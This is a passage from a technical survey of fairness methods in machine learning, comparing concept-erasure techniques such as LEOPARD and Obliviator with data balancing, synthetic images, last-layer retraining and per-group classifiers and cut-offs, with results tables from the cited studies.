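FaRM (2022) and KRaM (2023), by Somnath Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, train a neural network that spreads out the representations within each gender. They measure spread as the number of bits needed to store a set of representations at a given precision, a measure taken from rate–distortion theory. If the men alone fill as much space as everybody together, and so do the women, the two groups should overlap. But FaRM's measure depends only on averages of squares and products, so it does not distinguish the women at squared distance 5 from the men at 1 and 9.

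Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, match the whole distribution. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection that minimizes the *maximum mean discrepancy* between men and women:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=E\,k(r_m,r_m')+E\,k(r_w,r_w')-2\,E\,k(r_m,r_w)$$

Here $r_m$ and $r_m'$ are the projected representations of two randomly chosen men, and $r_w$ and $r_w'$ those of two women. This is the quantity in the ring example before the division by eight, so for two groups, minimizing it is equivalent to minimizing HSIC. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the two groups' distributions are identical.

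Developers choose how many dimensions the projection keeps. Used alone, LEOPARD has trouble with strong linear differences, so Saillenfest and Lemberger also tested a version that first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE. These are the results on Bias in Bios with frozen BERT representations, where always guessing the commoner gender is right 53.5% of the time:

| Method | Accuracy of predicting gender | Accuracy of predicting profession |
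|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 10 dimensions | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |

LEOPARD did worse on tweets with sentiment as the task and race as the attribute. With 15 dimensions, a probe detected race with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM both did better on both measures, with 53.7% for race and 73.9% for sentiment.

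The cause is the restriction to projections, which may have to discard many dimensions to hide an attribute that is encoded nonlinearly. On the rings, keeping only $x$ leaves the women at −1, 0 and 1 and the men at −3, 0 and 3. Every other direction leaves the same difference in spread, so the projection has to discard both dimensions. A nonlinear function can keep each person's direction from the origin and discard only the distance.

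### Obliviator

Obliviator, the method that Akbari and colleagues introduced, uses nonlinear functions and repeats two steps:

1. Train a small neural network, the encoder, to compute a new representation $r$ from the current one, $z'$. The loss favors a low HSIC with the attribute $a$ and a high HSIC with the original representation $z$, with $z'$ and, if labels are available, with the task label $y$:

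$$\min_{r}\;\mathrm{HSIC}(r,a)-\tau_z\,\mathrm{HSIC}(r,z)-\tau_{z'}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(r,z')-\tau_y\,\mathrm{HSIC}(r,y)$$

2. Solve an eigenvalue problem to find the functions of $r$ that vary most closely with $z$, $z'$ and $y$, using only functions that have no covariance with the attribute. Their values become the $z'$ of the next round.

The eigenvalue step compensates for a weakness of HSIC, which sums many relationships into one number. An encoder can therefore lose a weak relationship that the task needs while barely changing the total. The eigenvalue step makes such relationships easier for the next encoder to preserve. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without this step, the accuracy of predicting gender fell but levelled off above chance.

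They tested each method with three neural networks and seven support vector machines (SVMs) with Gaussian kernels, and reported the highest accuracy among the ten classifiers. Obliviator brought this accuracy close to chance on all three of their datasets. The best of the earlier methods stayed 12 to 14 percentage points above chance when BERT had been fine-tuned for the task, and 8 to 12 points when it had not. The comparison did not include LEOPARD. On frozen BERT representations of Bias in Bios, no earlier method came closer to chance than 8 points, whereas Saillenfest and Lemberger had found KRaM only 3 points above chance. Saillenfest and Lemberger had used a simpler neural network as their probe, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

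The last few points of accuracy take the longest to remove. Without profession labels, Obliviator took 8 minutes to hide gender in these representations, and it spent more than 5 of those minutes reducing the accuracy of gender prediction from 60% to chance.

After removal, the stronger language models, Llama 3.2 1B and DeepSeek 7B, kept more information about professions than BERT at the same level of gender leakage, while GPT-2 gave about the same trade-off as BERT. With DeepSeek and profession labels, task accuracy fell only slightly. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss of information depends partly on how a particular model entangles gender with profession, as well as on how the two are related in the world.

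More skewed samples had the opposite effect. The researchers varied the share of happy tweets in African-American English from 50% to 80%, with the reverse split among sad tweets, and applied Obliviator without sentiment labels:

| Happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy, no removal | Race predictable at 65% | Race predictable at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
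| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Removal lowered performance by less than one point in the balanced sample and by almost 15 points in the most skewed one, which has the same association of 0.6 as the thousand faces. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the skewed sample, which gives a distorted estimate of how race and the representation are related. But even a perfect estimate would not avoid the loss entirely, because when race predicts sentiment, removing information about race also removes some information about sentiment.

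### A decoder that receives the attribute

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, object to Obliviator's use of HSIC to decide what to keep. HSIC depends on scale as well as information, so it falls if an encoder shrinks every representation towards zero, even though no information is lost. Obliviator normalizes its representations, but Simai and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem in general.

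They measure what is kept by trying to reconstruct the original representation. An *autoencoder* has an encoder, which computes $r$ from $z$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $z$. If the decoder had only $r$ to work from, the encoder would have to store gender, because $z$ contains it. Simai and colleagues therefore give the decoder $d$ the person's gender as a separate input, and train both networks to minimize

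$$E\,\lVert z-d(r,a)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(r,a)$$

On the rings, the encoder needs to store only each person's direction from the origin, and the decoder can use gender to restore the distance. After training, developers use $r$ and need no gender labels for new people.

On Bias in Bios, the method kept much more information about professions than Obliviator did, although it used no profession labels. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without such labels:

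| Language model | Accuracy of predicting gender | Profession accuracy, autoencoder | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Chance is 53.7%, so the comparison for Llama is made where a good deal of gender information remains. Obliviator's results for DeepSeek also go lower than those for BERT, so a stronger language model did not always improve its results in these tests. For every method, the researchers reported the best of five training runs.

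The advantage was smaller on tweets when the sensitive attribute was race. When the task was to detect mentions of other users, the autoencoder only matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels.

The method comes with a theorem. Suppose that the attribute $a$ and some remaining content $u$ together determine $z$, that different combinations always give different representations, and that $u$ is independent of $a$. If the decoder reconstructs $z$ perfectly and $r$ is independent of $a$, then

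$$I(z;r)=H(z\mid a)=H(u)$$

and no other representation that is computed from $z$ and independent of the attribute can contain more information about $z$. The proof is short. Because the encoder computes $r$ from $z$ alone, and $r$ is independent of $a$,

$$I(z;r)=H(z\mid a)-H(z\mid r,a)$$

Perfect reconstruction makes the last term zero. Once the attribute is known, only $u$ remains uncertain, so $H(z\mid a)=H(u\mid a)$, and independence makes this equal to $H(u)$. On the rings, $z$ contains 3 bits, 1 for gender and 2 for direction, and $r$ keeps the 2 bits for direction.

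The assumption that $u$ is independent of $a$ fails when the two are correlated in the data. In the thousand faces, age group is part of the remaining content and predicts gender correctly 80% of the time, so a representation that reveals age group is not independent of gender.

Perfect reconstruction may still be possible in such a case, but it no longer guarantees a useful representation. The encoder could store whether a person fits the majority pattern, meaning an older man or a younger woman. This is true of 80% of the men and 80% of the women, so it reveals nothing about gender. A decoder that is also given the person's gender can work out the age group. But half of the people who fit the pattern are older, and so are half of those who do not, so a final classifier that isn't given gender would learn nothing about age.

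Simai and colleagues tested violations of different strengths in a simulation with three hidden numbers. They strengthened the correlation between one of these numbers and the attribute until the number determined the attribute completely. Probes for the attribute stayed near chance throughout. The two unrelated numbers could still be recovered almost perfectly, while the correlated one became gradually harder to recover. The theorem also describes an ideal outcome, which training on a finite sample may not reach.

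### How much a failed probe proves

A failed probe is only weak evidence that the attribute is gone. Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder with four hidden layers, and their neural network probes could not predict gender from its representation better than chance, but an SVM was right about 80% of the time. When they reduced the same representation to fewer dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM. The original representation had contained the gender information in a form that made the networks hard to train.

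They recommend also checking a probe's accuracy on its own training data. A flexible classifier can usually memorise which examples are men and which are women if the groups do not overlap. If it cannot, the groups probably overlap. As Obliviator progressed, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell almost to chance. High training accuracy, however, does not prove that information about gender remains, because a flexible enough classifier can memorise any finite sample.

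Someone who knows how the removal works may also be able to reverse it. Simai and colleagues showed this with representations of toxic and harmless prompts from the language model Qwen2.5-7B. New probes distinguished the two with 86.8% accuracy. An earlier method, which matches the average and covariance of the two groups, reduced this to 71.3%. But its transformation is invertible, and after the researchers undid it, accuracy rose to 84.9%.

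An independence test avoids the choice of a probe. Simai and colleagues calculated HSIC between race and the erased representations of tweets they had not used for training, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to see how high it gets by chance. For each task, they tested 20 separate samples of 1,000 tweets and 20 of 5,000, with a threshold that independent data would exceed in about one sample out of 20. None of the 1,000-tweet samples exceeded it on either task, but 13 of the 5,000-tweet samples did on the mention task and 10 did on the sentiment task. The erased representations therefore still contain some information about race, although the best of three additional probes on the mention task reached only 57.3%, where chance is 50.1%.

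## The case for balancing the training data instead

Supporters of balancing object that removing gender from a network's representation does not address the cause of the network's reliance on it. A network trained to predict age relies on gender because the two are correlated in its training data, so developers should balance the data to remove that correlation. Once gender carries no information about age, using it no longer reduces the training error, though the network may still encode gender, especially after pretraining on faces.

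### Subsampling, oversampling and reweighting

The thousand faces include 400 each of older men and younger women, but only 100 each of older women and younger men. *Subsampling* discards faces at random until every combination is as small as the rarest, which leaves 100 of each. *Oversampling* repeats the faces in the rare combinations, here four times each, for a total of 1,600. *Reweighting* keeps every face once but multiplies its loss by a weight. With $n$ faces in total and $n_{y,a}$ faces of age group $y$ and gender $a$, the weight is

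$$w_{y,a}=\frac{n}{4\,n_{y,a}}$$

Older men and younger women get a weight of 1000/(4 × 400) = 0.625, and older women and younger men get 1000/(4 × 100) = 2.5. Every combination then has a total weight of 250, so half of the men and half of the women are older by weight. Gender therefore adds ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 to the log-odds. If the skin cue is right 75% of the time, the best classifier now gives every face with an "older" cue a score of 0.75, whether a man's or a woman's.

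On data with the original correlation, ignoring gender lowers accuracy from 80% to 75%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression models, which can predict better by using a spurious feature as long as the correlation persists. Balancing therefore makes sense if developers expect the correlation to change or think predictions should not depend on it even if it persists.

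### Group totals and groups within each label

Some developers balance only the total numbers of men and women, with a weight of $n/(2n_a)$. The thousand faces already include 500 of each, so every weight is 1 and nothing changes. Breaking the association between gender and age requires equal numbers of men and women within each age group. The weight $n_y/(2n_{y,a})$ does this, and again gives 0.625 and 2.5. The two formulas agree here only because the age groups are the same size. In general, the earlier formula also makes the task labels equally common.

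In the earlier set of 900 men and 100 women, the only problem is the shortage of women. Both kinds of balancing give each man a weight of 0.56 and each woman a weight of 5. Mistakes about women then count for more, but the network still has only 100 women to learn from, so new photographs of women would help more than larger weights.

### Experiments that support balancing

The effect of a shortage is clearest in chest X-rays. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 diseases and varied the share of female patients in the training set from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. They kept the size of the training set fixed and included equal numbers of male and female cases of each disease, so sex could not serve as a shortcut. They repeated the experiment with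 20 random splits.

Networks trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even with a 25/75 split, the average AUROC for the smaller group was significantly lower than with balanced data. The imbalance didn't help the larger group, since networks trained on a balanced set did about as well on men as networks trained only on men. The pattern was the same for two other network designs and a second X-ray collection. This is better evidence than Puc and colleagues' comparison of three ready-made age models, which differed in much more than their gender ratios.

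For correlated data, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, compared several kinds of balancing on Bias in Bios, the set of biographies labelled by profession and gender:

| What they balanced | Method | Training examples | Accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 257,000 | 82.3% | 0.160 |
| Gender totals | Subsampling | 237,000 | 82.1% | 0.159 |
| Gender within each profession | Subsampling | 37,000 | 79.4% | 0.097 |
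| Gender within each profession | Reweighting | 257,000 | 75.7% | 0.139 |
| Gender and profession jointly | Subsampling | 5,000 | 66.1% | 0.109 |
| Gender and profession jointly | Reweighting | 257,000 | 74.7% | 0.074 |

Balancing the total numbers of men and women had almost no effect, as the example of the thousand faces would suggest. Balancing the genders within each profession reduced the gap by 40% and lowered accuracy by three points. Joint subsampling failed because it cut every combination of 28 professions and two genders to the size of the rarest, which left too little data.

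In the same experiments, adversarial removal reached 81.1% accuracy with a gap of 0.127, and INLP reached 70.5% with a gap of 0.067. When the task was classifying the sentiment of tweets and the attribute was race, subsampling raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0% and cut the gap from 0.310 to 0.215. Adversarial removal did about equally well (74.3% and 0.222) but took 36 times as long as ordinary training, while subsampling was faster than ordinary training. Adversarial removal with several attribute classifiers reduced the gap further, to 0.185. Han and colleagues acknowledge that INLP and adversarial removal with several classifiers can do better with more tuning.

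They also gave a network the author's race as an extra input instead of removing that information. The gap more than doubled, to 0.652, with unbalanced tweets, but fell to 0.138 with balanced ones, and accuracy rose to 74.9%. Access to race widened the gap only when the training data made race a useful predictor of sentiment. However, this network requires the author's race for every prediction, so it often can't be used.

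*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares balancing with more elaborate methods on two image and two text datasets. It measures *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and attribute the model handles worst. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, and the rarest combination was blond men, with 1,387 of about 163,000 training images.

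Of the rival methods, Just Train Twice trains a model briefly and then trains another with the brief model's mistakes repeated many times. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) keeps raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss. The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for every method:

| Method | Uses attribute labels in training | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA | Average over four datasets | Minutes per pass through the data |
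|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 79.7% | 73.5% | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 74.1% | 74 |
| Reweighting groups | Yes | 84.3% | 78.4% | 33 |
| Subsampling groups | Yes | 85.6% | 78.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 80.5% | 39 |

Group DRO's lead comes from one dataset, on contradictions between sentences, where it scored 78.0% and no other method reached 70%. On the other three datasets, the differences between it and balancing were within the margin of error. Every method needed attribute labels in the validation data, which developers use to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, and the drop was smallest for subsampling groups.

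Developers can also collect a balanced dataset from the start. For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) labelled about 7,000 random faces from a huge public photo collection, estimated the racial composition of each country's photographs, and adjusted how many they took from each country. They stopped sampling from the United States and Europe once they had enough White faces. The finished dataset contains 108,501 faces in seven racial groups.

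The FairFace paper compares versions of the same network trained on FairFace and on three older datasets, all tested on photographs from Twitter, news outlets and protests. The model trained on FairFace identified gender with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the one trained on CelebA. Its lowest accuracy for any combination of race and gender was 87%, for East Asian men. A model trained on LFWA+, which contains mostly White faces, correctly identified the gender of only 43% of Black women.

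Balance may not be the main reason models trained on FairFace are more accurate. Kärkkäinen and Joo also class UTKFace, a set of 20,000 faces, as racially balanced, yet a model trained on it was 90.4% accurate, compared with 94.1% for one trained on 18,000 FairFace images. FairFace wasn't built from the celebrity photographs and web searches used for many older datasets, so its faces are probably more typical.

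### Why large networks can defeat reweighting

A large enough network can fit every training example almost perfectly. Its loss on each face is close to zero, so multiplying it by 2.5 makes little difference. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) showed the effect in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* by training networks of increasing width to classify hair colour in CelebA, with reweighting. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in its worst group. The widest networks made no training errors and had a lower average test error, but their worst-group error exceeded 60%.

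The same happens in logistic regression without regularization, which converges to the largest-margin classifier on separable data whatever the weights.

Sagawa and colleagues suggest that training favours solutions that require memorising fewer examples. If a network must get all of the thousand faces right, relying on gender means memorising 200 exceptions, while relying on a skin cue that is right 75% of the time means memorising 250. Training would therefore favour gender, and reweighting changes neither number. After subsampling to 400 faces, gender still has 200 exceptions but the skin cue has only 100, so training would favour the skin cue. Oversampling probably has the same weakness as reweighting, because a network that has memorised one face has also memorised its copies.

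Subsampling kept only 3.4% of the CelebA training images, yet a large network trained on them had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The narrow network trained with reweighting on all the data had a slightly higher average error, 11.3%. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can also help when features have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common.

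Idrissi and colleagues nevertheless found reweighting almost as good as subsampling. They used worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training, which can halt a network before it memorises the exceptions. They recommend trying subsampling first because it depends less on stopping at the right moment. If the rarest combination has very few examples, developers can use the balanced sample to retrain only the final classifier, which needs less data.

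### Balanced labels with unbalanced predictions

The best-known evidence against balancing comes from Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*. They trained networks to recognise objects in everyday photographs (the COCO dataset) and activities in pictures of people (imSitu). They then measured how well the gender of the person shown could be inferred from the labels and from the networks' predictions. This leakage differs from the kind a probe finds in a representation.

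*Dataset leakage* is the accuracy of a classifier $f$ that guesses a person's gender $a_i$ from the true labels $Y_i$ of the image, such as "plate" and "table". *Model leakage* is the accuracy of another classifier, $f'$, that guesses gender from the network's predictions $\hat Y_i$:

$$\lambda_D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f(Y_i)=a_i],\qquad \lambda_M=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[f'(\hat Y_i)=a_i]$$

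Networks make mistakes, and random mistakes would hide some of the gender information in the labels. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the network, and measured dataset leakage again. *Bias amplification* is model leakage minus this adjusted figure. Guessing gives 50%:

| Training data | Images | Dataset leakage | Adjusted dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification, points |
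|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 22,826 | 67.7% | 60.5% | 70.5% | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 6,156 | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.2% | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 24,301 | 68.3% | 56.5% | 76.9% | 20.5 |
| imSitu, balanced | 14,684 | 54.0% | 53.2% | 74.8% | 21.6 |

The balanced sets had equal or nearly equal numbers of men and women for every label. Balancing reduced dataset leakage almost to the level of random guessing, but model leakage fell by only seven points on COCO and two on imSitu, so amplification did not fall. The networks also became less accurate because they had fewer images to learn from, with F1 scores dropping from 53.8 to 42.9 on COCO and from 40.1 to 33.9 on imSitu.

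Wang and colleagues attribute the bias that remains after balancing to unlabelled content. Suppose a dataset has as many men cooking as women, but children often appear in cooking scenes and are not labelled. A network may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the dataset, the network will then predict cooking too often for women. Developers cannot balance a dataset for content that is not labelled, and COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object.

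Adversarial removal worked better in these experiments. Without balancing, it cut amplification to 4.6 points on COCO and 6.6 on imSitu, and F1 fell by only one or two points. Combining it with balanced data gave the lowest amplification, 2.5 and 4.6 points, but F1 fell to 39.0 and 30.4.

The measurement may exaggerate amplification because the classifier for model leakage received the network's raw scores, while the one for dataset leakage received only yes-or-no labels. Scores can reveal gender even when decisions do not, as they did for the thousand faces with the 85% cue. Still, if the labels carry almost no information about gender and the scores carry a lot, men and women with the same labels must be getting different scores.

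Other researchers dispute how to measure amplification. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, criticised an older measure for mixing up different kinds of amplification and ignoring how common each group is. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, objected that the leakage measure depends on the choice of classifier and does not distinguish between gender influencing the predicted task and the task influencing the predicted gender. On balanced COCO data, they found amplification close to zero, whereas Wang and colleagues had found ten points.

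Yet Tokas and colleagues found evidence supporting the explanation based on unlabelled content. They trained a network to predict gender from the balanced COCO images and progressively masked the people. The share of the prediction that came from the surroundings rose from 46% to 49%, and in one example the network increasingly focused on skis and ski poles, which were not labelled in that dataset.

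### Synthetic images for rare combinations

Balancing is also difficult when some combinations are rare in the data. *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (2025) describes an attempt to find 50 X-rays each of younger men, older men, younger women and older women for each of 14 diseases. A collection of almost 109,000 images had enough for only five diseases and nearly enough for a sixth. Image generators can be used to fill such gaps, and perhaps to balance unlabelled content as well.

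In *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to replace the people in COCO photographs, making one version of each photograph with a woman and one with a man and keeping the background the same. Every object, colour and combination of objects outside the replaced area, labelled or not, therefore occurs equally often with each gender. For each version, they generated 30 candidates and kept the one that best matched the prompt and the original objects and colours.

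To test the result, they measured amplification on real photographs, as Wang and colleagues had. They also hid the people in test images and counted how many times more often the network predicted one gender than the other, where 1 is ideal. Recognition is mean average precision, for which 100 is perfect:

| Training data | Recognition | Gender ratio with people hidden | Amplification, points |
|---|---|---|---|
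| Original | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Subsampled | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Oversampled | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Original plus generated | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Generated only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Adversarial removal reduced amplification further, to 3.3 points, but recognition fell to 63.3. Training on generated images alone gave nearly the same accuracy as training on the original data, with far less bias.

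Mixing real and generated images created a new shortcut. The original photographs showed more men, so most of the added images showed women, and the network learned to associate traces of the generator with women. When Hirota and colleagues regenerated random body parts in the test photographs, the mixed-data network's predictions fell from 3.7 men for every woman to 1.5. The ratio barely changed for the network trained only on generated images, from 1.9 to 1.8.

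More recent work tries to control what the generator adds. *DDB* (2025) edits only selected regions of real photographs to create scarce combinations, then uses an ordinarily trained classifier to help discard unsuitable results. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) notes that images from a general-purpose generator often differ from the training data and may not follow the prompt, so it fine-tunes the generator on that data.

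Medical image generators can now produce images for specified patient characteristics. *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography* (2025) adds generated X-rays for under-represented groups until those groups match the majority in number. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) introduces a generator that accepts sex, age and race as well as findings, and examines whether its images are more useful for pretraining or mixed with real ones.

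An experiment with chest CT scans favours pretraining. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), a classifier trained first on balanced synthetic scans and then on just 1% of the real ones outperformed one trained on all the real scans, both on average and for the worst-performing group. A comparison that held the data fixed indicated that the gain came from the order of training. Using synthetic and real images in separate stages may also prevent the shortcut that Hirota and colleagues found, because the generator's traces cannot distinguish one group from another within either stage.

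A generator can fill a gap in the training data only if it produces good images of the missing group, but it learns from the same unbalanced data. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) calls this the "imbalanced generator problem". It tests whether a generator with a separate component for demographic attributes can produce images of combinations that the researchers deliberately left out of its training data.

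## The case for keeping the attribute and correcting the predictions

Removal and balancing both try to stop a network from learning or keeping the link between gender and age. Other researchers consider gender information in a representation harmless as long as the final classifier does not misuse it. They leave the representation's 512 numbers unchanged and change only how the model turns them into a decision. They also argue that a model sometimes needs the attribute, for example when a disease looks different in men and women.

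### Why a medical model may need the attribute

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, examine two requirements. Marginal invariance means that the representation $Z$ is independent of the group $A$. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same diagnosis $Y$:

$$Z\perp A\qquad\text{and}\qquad Z\perp A\mid Y$$

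Marginal invariance implies demographic parity, and class-conditional invariance implies equalized odds. Petersen and colleagues argue that both demand too much.

Marginal invariance causes errors whenever a disease is more common in one group. Breast cancer is much more common in women, but a model with an invariant representation must predict it equally often for both sexes. It therefore has to miss cases in women or raise false alarms in men. The two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence.

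Class-conditional invariance allows groups to differ in how common a disease is, but not in how it appears. Suppose that sick men have a severity of 1, 2 or 3, each equally often, and sick women have a severity of 2, 3 or 4, each equally often. To give both groups the same distribution while keeping each group's patients in order of severity, the encoder must represent a woman with severity 3 the same way as a man with severity 2. A man and a woman who are equally ill then get different risk scores. To do this, the encoder must detect sex and treat men and women differently, which the rule was meant to prevent.

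The same problem arises when a diagnosis is harder to make in one group, for instance because breast or fat tissue obscures part of the image. A good model would be less confident about those patients, but an invariant representation prevents this. Equal error rates do not require an invariant representation, because decisions can be wrong equally often in two groups whose risk scores have different distributions.

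Petersen and colleagues see a possible advantage in encoding group membership. A model given recorded race or sex as an input inherits society's categories, whereas one that learns from images alone might pick up only the physical differences that matter for the diagnosis. It might represent these on a continuous scale, and so work better for mixed-race or nonbinary patients. They call this "a highly idealized view" and accept that a model that encodes group membership can discriminate. They conclude that invariance is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and that developers should test performance in every patient group.

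The argument is theoretical and applies to strict invariance. Petersen and colleagues accept that milder penalties, which only discourage a model from encoding the attribute more strongly than necessary, may be useful.

### Retraining only the final classifier

The simplest correction is *last-layer retraining*. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proceed as follows:

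1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced data.
2. Discard the final classifier and freeze the other layers.
3. Take a small set of examples that the network has not seen, and subsample it until every combination of task label and attribute is equally common.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to the representations of these examples, with a penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero. Repeat this with ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

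Gender does not help predict age in a balanced set, so for the thousand faces the new classifier would use the skin cue instead of gender, even though the representation still contains gender.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method on four standard benchmarks. Group DRO, the comparison method, needs attribute labels for the whole training set, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the small one:

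| Task | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, retrained | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair (CelebA) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Land or water bird (Waterbirds) | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Contradiction between sentences (MultiNLI) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

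The 41-point gain on CelebA partly reflects a weak baseline. Idrissi and colleagues reached 79.7% on the same task with ordinary training, after tuning its hyperparameters for accuracy on the worst group.

The method can work only if the representation already contains the features that the task needs. This can be tested directly on Waterbirds, whose images are photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. When 95% of the training images had the matching background, the network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the ordinary test images and 93.7% on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. Even a network that had never seen a mismatched background scored 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on the ordinary test images. The networks trained on land and water backgrounds had learned to recognise birds well, but their final classifiers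 gave too much weight to the background.

All of them had been pretrained on everyday photographs, which probably helped. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results without pretraining, using artificial images that combined an easy feature with a harder one. The results differed when the shortcut was always right in training and the genuine feature was much harder to learn. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that a hard feature can become difficult to read once a network relies on an easy one.

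*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigated why earlier researchers had seen gains even when the small retraining set was not deliberately balanced. When that set had the same group balance as the training set, retraining did no better than ordinary training. This result did not support the paper's initial hypothesis that fitting a classifier to unseen examples helps by itself. Last-layer retraining is therefore mostly a low-compute form of balancing, applied to one layer.

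### One final classifier per group

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, propose a *domain-independent* classifier. All images pass through the same encoder, but each group has its own final classifier:

1. For each training image, compute the representation and pass it to the classifier for that person's group.
2. Use the error to update the encoder and that classifier only.
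3. For a new image, run all the classifiers and add up their scores for each label.

If $s(y,d,x)$ is the score that the classifier for group $d$ gives to label $y$, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\sum_d s(y,d,x)$$

so the model does not need to know the new person's group.

The thousand faces show why adding the scores helps. The men's classifier trains only on men, so it cannot use gender to tell older from younger people. But 80% of its examples are older, so its score for every face starts at log-odds of 1.39, and the 75% skin cue adds or subtracts 1.10. The women's classifier starts at −1.39. For a face with an "older" cue, the two scores are 2.49 and −0.29, for a total of 2.20. For a face with a "younger" cue, the total is −2.20. The starting points cancel, so the decision depends only on the cue. Using only the classifier for the person's own gender would bring back the original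 bias.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with others on two datasets. The first contains small pictures of ten kinds of object. In training, 95% of the pictures were in colour for five kinds and in greyscale for the other five, while the test set had equal numbers of both. The second is CelebA, with 34 facial attributes to recognise and test weights that make men and women count equally:

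| Method | Objects, accuracy | CelebA, mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.5% | 74.7% |
| Oversampling | 89.1% | 77.6% |
| Adversarial, confusion loss | 83.8% | 71.9% |
| Adversarial, gradient reversal | 84.1% | – |
| One classifier per group, own group's only | 88.9% | 73.8% |
| One classifier per group, scores added | 92.0% | 76.3% |

Adversarial removal did worse than ordinary training on both datasets. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained a network on colour pictures alone, so the task did not require it to distinguish colour from greyscale. A linear probe could still tell the two apart with 82% accuracy. They conclude that the information arises naturally from features that help recognise objects, so training a network to remove it damages those features.

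However, oversampling did best on CelebA, so the comparison does not favour separate classifiers over balancing. Each separate classifier learns from only part of the data. On the CelebA validation images, separate classifiers always helped when at least 80% of the people with an attribute were of one gender, but with less skew, the effect of having less training data could outweigh the benefit.

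### A different cut-off for each group

Developers can also leave the whole model unchanged and adjust only the score that a person needs. If $f(x)$ is the score and $t_a$ is the cut-off for group $a$, the decision is

$$\hat Y=1\quad\text{if}\quad f(x)\ge t_a$$

With the 75% skin cue, men in the thousand faces score 0.92 or 0.57 and women 0.43 or 0.08, so a shared cut-off of 0.5 admits only men. Now set the cut-off at 0.7 for men and 0.3 for women:

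| Group | Admitted at 0.5 | Admitted with separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Older men | 100% | 75% |
| Younger men | 100% | 25% |
| Older women | 0% | 75% |
| Younger women | 0% | 25% |

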